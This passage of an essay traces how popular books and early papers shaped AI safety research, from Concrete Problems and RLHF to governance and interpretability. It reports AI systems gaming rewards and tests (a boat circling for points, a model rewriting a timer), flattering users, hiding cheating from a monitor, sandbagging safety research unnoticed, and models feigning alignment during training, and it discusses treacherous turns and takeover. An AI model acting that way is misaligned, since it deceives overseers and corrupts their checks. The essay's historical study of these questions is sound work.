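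This won over people whom the book had not persuaded. Oren Etzioni, who was about to publish his poll against Bostrom, told a reporter that "these are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei quoted the remark in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Transcript* (Conn, 2016). He thought sceptics such as Etzioni had mostly objected that it was unclear how anyone could work on the risk. MIT Technology Review described the paper as Google's attempt at "a middle way".

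The main idea lost in the rewriting was that an AI might act strategically. A robot misuses chemicals in an office because it does not know that offices are different. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI changes its behaviour because it recognises that people can no longer stop it. Teaching an AI to recognise unfamiliar situations and become cautious would solve the problem with the chemicals but would do nothing to prevent a treacherous turn.

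"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a system could exploit but should not, so that its designers notice if it does. It warns, in one sentence, that a sufficiently capable system might recognize a trip wire, leave it alone and do harm less obviously. Bostrom had built much of his case on that possibility. Taylor (2016), in a rival agenda from MIRI, set a stricter standard, under which a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system has not discovered some fact or cannot think of some plan. In 2016, however, nobody had a system on which to test whether a solution met that standard.

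Amodei told his interviewer, Seth Baum, that his disagreement with people like Bostrom was tactical. He thought Bostrom's scenarios would come about through an extremely powerful system with one of the five problems. But he wanted to work where a researcher can guess at a failure, test for it and try again.

The definition of an accident has another limit, because it measures failure against what the designer intended. The scoring of Washington's teachers harmed people even where it worked as the district intended. Amodei and colleagues listed fairness as a related problem for others to study, although the two can overlap. When Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas, critics of biased algorithms saw discrimination, and Amodei used the same incident to explain distributional shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with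 real cases to look for aspects of the failures that the classification did not address.

### The boat that went in circles

Six months after *Concrete Problems* came out, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) used a video game to illustrate two ideas from *Concrete Problems*. Amodei wrote the new piece with Jack Clark after moving to OpenAI. It describes a system that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

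The boat found a lagoon where three targets reappeared soon after it hit them, and it circled there indefinitely. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. If a proper race took 100 seconds and passed 50 targets, and the three in the lagoon reappeared every five seconds, a boat that circled for 100 seconds would hit 60.

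DeepMind (2020) attributed the mistake to reward shaping, the practice of giving a system small rewards along the way because a single reward at the finish is hard to learn from. Unless the designer chooses the small rewards carefully, they change which behaviour is best. The boat had no plan to deceive anyone and no understanding of racing, so the example is weak evidence about superintelligence.

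OpenAI suggested several remedies. The system could imitate human players, learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish, or get direct feedback from people on its behaviour. OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Amodei and Christiano worked on the last of these remedies with researchers at DeepMind. A person cannot watch every second of training, which may last for thousands of hours of play. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained a second neural network, now usually called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Three processes run at the same time:

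1. The system acts, and training changes it so that it collects as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, then:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) ÷ [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

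Only the difference between the totals matters, as with the Elo ratings used to predict chess results. The loss for each comparison is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

Suppose a reward model gives a clip of the boat circling a total reward of 3 and a clip of it racing a total of 1. It predicts that a person will prefer the circling with probability 0.88. The person chooses the racing, which the model gave a probability of 0.12, so the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the total for circling and raises the total for racing. Once the two totals have swapped, the loss is 0.13 and the boat gets more reward for racing, without anyone having had to define a good race.

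Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time. Every choice then has a probability of at least 5 per cent, so a single mistake cannot distort the model much.

| Task | Comparisons | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed: better than the true reward in one driving game, but stuck on the first level of Q*bert |
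| A backflip by a simulated one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |

The backflip is the most telling result because anyone can recognise a backflip, but nobody knew how to write a reward for one. For the other tasks, contractors with no knowledge of the method typically took three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost only about $36 in labour at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

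They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012. Their contribution was to make that approach work with deep learning. They also described the algorithm as a special case of Stuart Russell's assistance game in which the person can only state preferences.

Their experiments also produced a new kind of reward hacking. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The reward model captured only part of what people wanted, and the system maximised that part. Asking people for new comparisons as the behaviour changed prevented this, so the method depends on people continuing to notice what is wrong.

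### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI began to apply the method to language models in 2019. The developers first train a model to predict text. People then compare two or more answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to score answers from these choices. Finally, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original:

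reward = score − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original)

If the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to give some answer, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to get a high score from the reward model.

In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed in November, and the technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard part of training chatbots. Developers have since added other sources of reward, including judgements by other AI models and automatic tests of code.

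Researchers revised the list of problems as the systems changed. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021), written in response to the new large models, used four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Safe exploration, which matters most for robots that learn by trial and error, no longer had its own heading.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

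Human approval is also a measure that a system can exploit. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that please them.

Programming models have exploited automatic graders more directly, by tampering with tests and with the measurement of their work. In 2025 the evaluation group METR asked an OpenAI model to make a program run faster, and the model rewrote the timer so that the program always appeared fast. This resembles the cleaning robot switching off its camera.

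The strategic behaviour that the 2016 paper mostly left out has also begun to appear. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and some wrote that they were going to cheat. When OpenAI's researchers trained a model with a penalty for such thoughts, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Training had rewarded cheating that the monitor missed, so the model did not need a long-term plan to learn this. But the paper had warned of this result in its sentence about trip wires, and developers now have to allow for it.

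A better proxy cannot remove the problem entirely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if no change in a system's behaviour can raise one while lowering the other. Across all possible behaviours, including randomised ones, this holds only if one of the rewards is constant, meaning it scores every behaviour the same. Useful unhackable pairs exist if the system can choose from only a limited set of behaviours. The theorem shows that a hack is possible but not that training will find it, so better rewards and closer supervision could still help.

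### A break with the books, or a result of them

One can read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a break with *Superintelligence*. It leaves out the book's forecasts and vocabulary, and takes much of its material from the machine learning literature. Amodei traced the interest in safety to speech recognisers at Baidu and Google that worked almost as well as a person on clear recordings but failed on accents. Judged by its content, the paper is evidence that deep learning shaped the agenda, since the problems it describes appear when people train systems.

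The other reading is that the book created the paper's audience and helped bring in funding for part of the work. Amodei had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. The paper names Steinhardt's 2015 essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* as one of its inspirations. That essay opens with the public debate about AI risk, including Bostrom's best-seller and the $10 million for research, and gives the debate as the reason for AI researchers to set out their own views. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's first programme, which Musk's gift had made possible. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* says more generally that these arguments, which Bostrom set out most fully, redirected millions of dollars and many careers.

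Both readings understate the role of the older community. Open Philanthropy records that Steinhardt and Amodei went with Holden Karnofsky to meet MIRI in 2013, a year before *Superintelligence* came out. They already knew the arguments and the people, and would probably have written about safety at some point without the book. Its publicity better explains why they did so in 2015 and 2016, and why newspapers reported on a technical paper with almost no new results.

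The paper then began to influence funding. In a piece with the same title, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He also disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.

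## Problems the books and talks passed over

Much of what AI safety researchers worked on in 2026 hardly appeared in the research agendas of 2014 to 2018. Each such problem has three possible explanations. The popular authors may have omitted it, although other people were already discussing it. They may have written about it without many researchers taking it up. Or nobody could have described it usefully, because the systems that cause it did not yet exist. The authors are responsible only in the first case, while in the second the responsibility lies with their readers and those readers' funders.

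Choosing between these explanations requires checking what the popular works contained, what other people were writing at the time, and how soon researchers and money followed. This check is unnecessary for biased algorithms and unemployment, because each had its own popular books.

### Misuse by people

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as fraud or political repression, whereas Bostrom's paperclip machine causes harm that its makers never wanted. Twenty-six researchers published a broad survey of misuse in February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). They included Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both written about accidents. The paper observed that the AI safety literature dealt with unintended harm and that nobody had yet analysed malicious uses comprehensively.

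*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI would make existing attacks easier, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. It also predicted new kinds of attack, such as attacks on the AI systems that defenders rely on, and attacks that were more precise and harder to trace. One of its examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to one victim. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a criminal can fool two people a day either by writing 20 tailored messages that each have a one in ten chance of working, or by sending 20,000 identical ones that each have a one in 10,000 chance. A program that could write 20,000 tailored messages a day with the same one in ten success rate would fool 2,000 people.

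Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, so their forecasts are easy to check. They predicted that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people, which has since happened. They also wanted researchers in sensitive areas to assess the risks of their work before publishing it. A year later OpenAI, where three of them had worked, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

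The popular books on superintelligence mostly omitted the misuse of weaker AI systems, although *Life 3.0* discussed autonomous weapons. Their writers could have covered the subject. Open Philanthropy judged in 2015 that misuse might matter as much as losing control of AI, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed "abuse" among the related problems that it left to others. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) mentioned cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and software that helps governments find dissidents, but concluded that faster progress in AI would still probably do more good than harm in the short and medium term. His omission of misuse from his popular work therefore looks like a choice of priorities rather than an oversight.

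Companies now treat misuse as a reason to hold back products. Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of its most capable new models until its filters against misuse improved.

### Races between companies and states

Brundage and colleagues left out the danger that developers would neglect safety to get ahead of one another, although they considered it urgent. *Superintelligence* had covered it in its chapters on strategy, and Bostrom had already modelled it with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, each team can improve its chance of finishing first by taking less care. The danger can increase with more teams, more hostility between them and, surprisingly, better information about how far the other teams have got.

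Bostrom's 2017 paper explains how a close race would make the control problem harder. If the safety work takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the AI is finished, a developer with a year's lead has time to do it, but one with a month's lead would fall behind. A close race also rules out safeguards that make a system much slower. And the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent with two competitors and 65 per cent with ten.

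Publishing research tightens a race, which supported Scott Alexander's case against OpenAI's early plan. Musk hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check, but Bostrom replied that open code would make them more alike, so they might all have the same flaw. Bostrom also named a "political problem" of getting the people who control advanced AI to use it for the common good. His January 2017 talk, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, was about how the two problems are linked.

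Allan Dafoe, who had answered Etzioni's poll with Russell, turned these concerns into a research programme at Bostrom's institute. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, divided the subject into three parts: what is technically possible, how companies and governments will behave, and what institutions people would ideally want. He listed four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a totalitarian government very hard to remove.
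- A sudden shift in military power could tempt a state to start a war, or a crisis could escalate faster than people can manage.
- Developers in a race could build superhuman systems with the wrong goals.
- Competition could force everyone to give up what they value, a little at a time, to keep their wealth and power.

The University of Oxford credits *Superintelligence* with raising questions for political scientists, such as how to deal with international races. Dafoe's introduction partly supports this, citing the book for the danger of machines with the wrong goals but the 2013 model for racing.

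This work received funding early, but researchers were slower to take it up. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) records that the largest of the Future of Life Institute's first grants, in 2015, was for a centre that would develop "policies to be enacted by governments, industry leaders, and others". In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "almost a dozen" people belonged to the governance group at Oxford, and he called scholarly attention to the subject "negligible". *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) described the field as in its infancy. The book included the problem, but only a small group worked on it before 2018, most visibly at the author's own institute.

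Some people in the field later saw this as a mistake. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, what the field had done wrong.

| Mistake | Experts who named it |
| --- | --- |
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the public | 6 |
| Helping to create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
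| Deferring to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Underestimating policy and public outreach | 3 |

Three out of 17 is a small share, but the question was open-ended, so the other 14 did not necessarily disagree. Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments. Holly Elmore, who favours a pause in AI development, suspected that people had wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. The sample was not representative, because everyone in it took existential risk at least somewhat seriously and nobody from MIRI was available.

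In his November 2026 essay, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A rule that binds every company would help solve Bostrom's problem, because no company would lose its lead by waiting. A pause by one company achieves much less. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that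 the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. American law would also leave foreign competitors free to continue.

### Garfinkel's criticism

Ben Garfinkel, who worked at Bostrom's institute, had made the experts' most common complaint in detail years earlier, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). He described a standard story in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other, its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues the goal with disastrous results. He objected that the story relies on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as optimisation power and general intelligence. Most of the published argument for the story was in *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and almost no sceptic had answered them point by point.

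His best objection concerned the order of events. In the story, the machine becomes capable and then receives a goal, but in machine learning, developers give a system feedback from the start, so its abilities and behaviour develop together. He also doubted that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn. Trained systems could already recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody could write down exactly how to do either.

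Garfinkel thought that fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on the long-term problems of AI safety, which he considered far too few. But he warned that a problem's importance alone does not make early work on it useful. For example, an Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the industrial revolution could have done little to make it turn out better for people today.

Garfinkel repeated the criticism in a 2020 interview, which the Future of Humanity Institute put on its website. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI* answered it with 80 minutes of recorded presentations. Much of the argument was still taking place in recordings six years after *Superintelligence*, which tends to support his complaint that people had written down so little.

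Other defenders accepted that people had read the old arguments too literally, but not that the arguments were wrong. They held that the orthogonality thesis shows only that a capable machine could have bad goals, and that further premises about training are needed to explain why it would. Evan Hubinger and colleagues supplied some in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Suppose a program learns to find its way out of mazes in which the exit is always green. It may have learned to look for exits or for green things, and its training score would be the same either way. If it also understood that it was in training, it might behave well so that its developers would not change its goal. This answers Garfinkel's point about the order of events, because the program can still learn the wrong goal even though developers give feedback throughout.

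It does not show how likely that outcome is. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubts that future systems will divide neatly into a goal and a model of the world, as many of the classic arguments assume. He expects developers to foresee problems and solve them, since nobody wants to build a misaligned system. Hubinger told McLean that theory had been the best option available before there were capable general-purpose models to experiment on. That is a good defence of the theoretical research, but a weaker one of confident predictions based on it. Garfinkel's doubt about a single sudden jump has held up so far, as several companies had models of similar ability in late 2026.

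### Losing control slowly

People might still lose control of AI without such a jump. Eric Drexler, another researcher at Bostrom's institute, suggested in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superhuman ability would come from a large collection of AI services. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and another train new services. Each has a limited task, so none needs a lasting goal, yet together they could improve very quickly. This idea develops Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents and has the same weakness, which is that customers may prefer agents. Companies now sell models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, although large teams of these models look somewhat like Drexler's collection of services.

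Paul Christiano described two gradual disasters in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, people use AI to improve whatever they can measure. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than it can measure safety, and a system may reduce the count by discouraging people from reporting crimes. As society depends more on such systems, people find it harder to notice and correct what has gone wrong. In the second, training rewards systems that gain influence, and these systems behave well until a crisis in which many of them fail at once.

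*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence even if no AI disobeys anyone. They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If a state gets, say, 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, it has a strong reason to keep its people healthy and educated. If a few AI companies come to pay that 80 per cent instead, that reason weakens, and people can no longer put pressure on the state by going on strike. The companies also gain influence over the law and can use it to replace more workers. The argument requires AI to do nearly everything that employers and governments need, and voters could act before that happens. Employment figures for 2026 show little sign of it so far.

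Bostrom had anticipated part of this in *Superintelligence*, which has a chapter on a world with many competing AIs, and slow erosion by competition is the last item on Dafoe's list. The two TED talks on superintelligence concentrated on a single dominant machine, and researchers developed the slower scenarios mostly after 2018. A sudden takeover remained the more familiar story. Seven of the experts McLean interviewed accepted it to some degree and two rejected it. Nora Belrose was more worried about permanent and extreme inequality, which she gave a chance of about 5 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for a takeover.

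### Looking inside networks and testing them

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network produces its answers. They look for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the answer changes. Black-box evaluation tests how a network behaves in chosen situations, without examining its inside. When McLean asked experts which research would reduce the danger most, six chose interpretability, two others spoke against it, and four chose black-box evaluation.

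The disagreement between Hubinger and Ajeya Cotra goes back to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Hubinger argued that behavioural tests can never rule out that a model is pretending to be safe, and that only examining its internals can. Cotra, who wanted more work on evaluation, thought it could provide perhaps 85 per cent of what developers need. She thought interpretability might provide the rest, but only after breakthroughs that might not come in time.

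People could see in 2015 that developers would need to understand their systems. Open Philanthropy wanted AI whose reasoning people could check, and researchers had begun to study what the parts of image-recognition networks respond to. The popular books and talks gave this need little attention. However, nobody could have foreseen how general-purpose models are now tested for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's boat-racing program of 2016, for example, could not write malicious software or lie about its intentions, so it had no such abilities to test.

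Interpretability later attracted so many people that it drew criticism. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. If he is right, one company and a few funders shaped this part of the agenda, with no popular book involved. Transformer also reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work.

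In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would stop trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, and concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a network's internal activity into text was more promising, and Anthropic had begun using this method to monitor its models, but Lindsey did not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

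Tests of behaviour can now stop a product, as they did in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In November the company's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* described a failure that is harder to catch. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as research on making AI more capable, but only about 10 per cent in matched tasks presented as safety research. The model did not tell users that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

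### Digital minds

Hardly anyone took up Bostrom's warning about "mind crime", the mistreatment of digital minds. He raised it in *Superintelligence*, and *Life 3.0* ended with a chapter on consciousness. But Bostrom left mind crime out of his TED talk, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* includes no similar problem.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), a chapter that circulated in draft from 2016, gave four reasons why people might mistreat digital minds without noticing. Policymakers are not used to considering the welfare of software. A mind inside a processor may have no face or voice to arouse sympathy. People may not know what counts as mistreatment, since something that hurts an animal might not hurt a mind built differently. Digital minds are also easy to copy, so one mistake could affect enormous numbers of them. Training already creates many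 versions of a system, most of which developers discard.

Copying would also cause trouble for democracy. If one digital citizen had a vote, and it and its copies each made one new copy a day, they would outnumber a million human voters after 20 days. Bostrom and colleagues saw only three ways to respond: deny some minds an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let political power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. Competition between states makes such choices harder, because if one country passed laws to protect digital workers, their owners could easily move them to another.

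Researchers became more interested in AI welfare once language models could hold a conversation. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility of conscious AI in the near future, and urged companies to start assessing their systems for signs of it. In 2025 Anthropic allowed some of its Claude models to end persistently abusive conversations, as a precaution. Nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model can suffer. Models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so they can produce such descriptions whether or not they feel anything.

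## What the cases share, where they differ, and how much the books caused

The table compares the main books and talks, along with the research paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The last three columns rate how well each work kept the conditions on its claims, defined its terms, and gave researchers something to solve or test.

| Work | Problem it made central | Route to the research agenda | Conditions | Terms | Solvable or testable |
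| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Superintelligence* | Controlling a machine more capable than people | Money, vocabulary and some recruits | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Bostrom's TED talk | Getting human values into a machine | None documented | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Harris's TED talk | Losing control of AI | None documented | No | No | No |
| Russell's TED talk | Machines that are unsure what people want | Publicised existing research | Partly | Yes | Yes |
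| *Life 3.0* | Getting AI to learn, adopt and retain human goals | Vocabulary; publicised existing research | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| *The Second Machine Age* and *Rise of the Robots* | Unemployment and inequality | Economists' advice on the 2015 priorities | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| *Weapons of Math Destruction* | Unfair and secretive scoring | Publicised existing research, mostly outside AI safety | Partly | Loosely | Partly |
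| *Concrete Problems* | Accidents in trained systems | Vocabulary and money | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column means that the work made a testable claim, not that the claim was right. Ford's forecast, for example, can be checked against employment figures, which so far mostly contradict it.

Tegmark, Russell and O'Neil all publicised research that was already under way. Tegmark's institute had funded work on his three problems two years before *Life 3.0*, Russell's group had published its theorem before his talk, and researchers had been holding workshops on fairness since 2014. The books and talk came too late to set these agendas, though they may have brought new people to them. *Superintelligence* is a partial exception because, although its problems were also older than the book, most of the money for work on them came afterwards.

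A work's influence on research depended little on the size of its audience. Harris's talk has had millions of views, while *Superintelligence* had sold about 250,000 copies by 2020. But the book's readers included Karnofsky, Musk and Altman, each of whom could direct millions of dollars.

The money also had more effect in AI safety than it would have had elsewhere. Musk's $10 million, spread over three years, was almost twice as much per year as the whole field had spent in 2014. A gift of that size would have made little difference to labour economics, and research on biased algorithms could draw on law, statistics and the social sciences. This is one reason a single book could matter more to AI safety than better-known books on jobs mattered to economics.

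### What recruits remembered

The most detailed evidence on recruitment is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Open Philanthropy invited people whose careers it expected to do an unusual amount of good. Most of the 217 respondents worked on or were interested in longtermist causes, which people choose for their effects on the far future and which include AI safety. Eli Rose, who wrote the survey report, thinks most of the influences respondents described took place between 2015 and 2018.

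Respondents rated 34 possible influences. An influence earned 1 point if it had slightly helped someone, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and it lost points if it had hindered them. On this and similar measures, organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit, written works 20 to 30 per cent, and local groups and online forums 10 to 20 per cent. The works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer were among the strongest influences. Bostrom's institute also did well, so the figure for written works leaves out part of his influence.

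The survey also asked people, without showing them a list, which four factors in their lives had mattered most. Only about 38 per cent of the 867 answers named a particular person, organisation, written work or group. Many of the others were things like a supportive family or an open mind. Among the answers that did name something particular, organisations received roughly 40 per cent of the credit, personal contacts 30 per cent and written works 15 per cent. Written works therefore made up about 6 per cent of all the answers (0.38 × 0.15).

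The answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents saw it on a list, but 13th or 15th when they answered without a list. It could also see who gave each answer, and it funded many of the organisations on the list.

A more serious problem is that the survey mainly recorded success stories. Suppose a book persuades 20 students to enter the field and puts off 30 who would otherwise have joined. The survey might include some of the 20 but almost none of the 30, so the book would look helpful even though it had left the field with ten fewer people.

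Interviews give a better idea of how a book can change a career. The organisation Nonlinear interviewed eleven AI safety researchers, and three named *Superintelligence* as particularly important. Alex Turner read it in 2017 while studying for a doctorate in AI, then changed both topic and supervisor. Stephen Casper moved from biology to statistics and machine learning. Scott Emmons credited both the book and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Others came by different routes. Justin Shovelain had been reading about AI safety on a mailing list since about 2003, and Dan Hendrycks went into AI because someone suggested it. The eleven were not a random sample, but Turner's and Casper's decisions are much stronger evidence of recruitment than a reader saying they want to change fields.

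These accounts also show why credit is hard to divide between books and organisations. 80,000 Hours referred readers of its career review to *Superintelligence*. Someone who followed that advice might later credit the charity, the book or both.

### A shared reading list

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) studied the community that grew up around such reading. The paper begins with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence* there, finds online forums and goes on to work at an AI company. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they did the research, says they examined career advice, web forums, forecasting, prize competitions and research. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, with its own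 values and ways of producing knowledge.

Shazeda Ahmed described *Superintelligence* as part of this community's canon in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast. But she gave more weight to money, saying that the ideas would not have risen quickly to public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. She also thought ChatGPT had alarmed people on the fringes of the community who had been sceptical.

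This helps explain how a book can recruit people for years, since clubs and career advisers keep recommending it. The evidence is weaker for the field's beginnings, because the researchers started work in 2022. Philanthropy is also not a completely separate explanation, because Karnofsky named the book as one of his reasons for funding the field.

The community's vocabulary had spread less widely among other AI researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about a tenth of whom worked on AI safety. Of these, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight, a term from *Concrete Problems*, and 33 per cent for the alignment problem. Some of this is ordinary specialisation, since 43 per cent were equally unfamiliar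 with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory. But only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and they may have been unusually interested in safety.

### Oxford's claim for its own book

The University of Oxford makes a stronger claim for *Superintelligence* in its case study for Britain's national research assessment. The summary says that the book and related research at Bostrom's institute "led to" changes in public understanding, policy and philanthropy. The detailed section says more cautiously that the book "helped to catalyse" a global conversation. Oxford had an interest in a generous account because the assessment affects how much public money universities receive.

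The evidence for these claims varies in quality. For the change in public understanding, Oxford relies partly on comments it collected from social media, which do not show how many readers were unmoved. For the effect on policy, it cites Bostrom's evidence to a House of Lords committee in October 2017. The committee then recommended more doctoral places in AI and machine learning, but those would also train people to make AI more capable. Its recommendation that applicants for research grants show awareness of possible misuse is closer to the institute's concerns, but the case study doesn't establish that Bostrom's evidence led to it.

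Oxford's best evidence is about Open Philanthropy, because Karnofsky had publicly explained his change of mind four years earlier. Even in this case, the university does not consider what Open Philanthropy would have done without the book, or how much progress in deep learning contributed.

### Topics that grew without a popular book

Deep learning explains researchers' choice of topics better than the books do. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counted papers published from 1985 to 2019 and found a marked rise from 2015. Interpretability contributed most to the rise, although none of the popular books or talks had focused on it. Papers on AI ethics had been increasing since 2003 and rose sharply from 2010, six years before O'Neil's book. Reward hacking and safe interruption were much closer to Bostrom's concerns but attracted few papers.

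These counts depend on what the searches included. *Expert Systems with Applications* had the most technical papers of any journal, and many of its authors may not have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The searches also missed much of the older community's work, which appeared on blogs or was never published because MIRI chose to withhold it. Even so, the results make it unlikely that popular books drove most of the growth in published research.

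The date when growth began is less informative. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) puts the start of regular publication on value alignment at around 2015. By then *Superintelligence* had come out, the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter and DeepMind's programs were playing Atari games, so any of these could have contributed. Some growth in safety research would also have come with the expansion of AI research as a whole. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that academic influence had grown in all five subfields they examined.

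A dataset from 2026 lists 323 events in the history of AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, including new organisations, papers and grants. Foundations and strategy, the family of topics that includes Bostrom's and MIRI's early work, falls from 67 per cent of the entries for 2005–2013 to 6 per cent for 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60 per cent. Its author warns that the counts reflect how much information went into the dataset, not how much happened, and that it covers recent years more thoroughly.

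The percentages also exaggerate the decline. The first period has only nine entries, so 67 per cent is six entries. The last has 82, excluding grants, so 6 per cent is about five. The number of entries on foundations and strategy therefore barely changed while other topics grew. These two topics already dominated the list before *Superintelligence* came out, so the book did not give them that position.

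Most of the field's growth happened long after the books. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 400 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2022, including non-technical work, and about 1,100 in 2025. At leading machine learning conferences, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. ChatGPT and its successors are a more likely cause of this growth than books that had been on sale for years.

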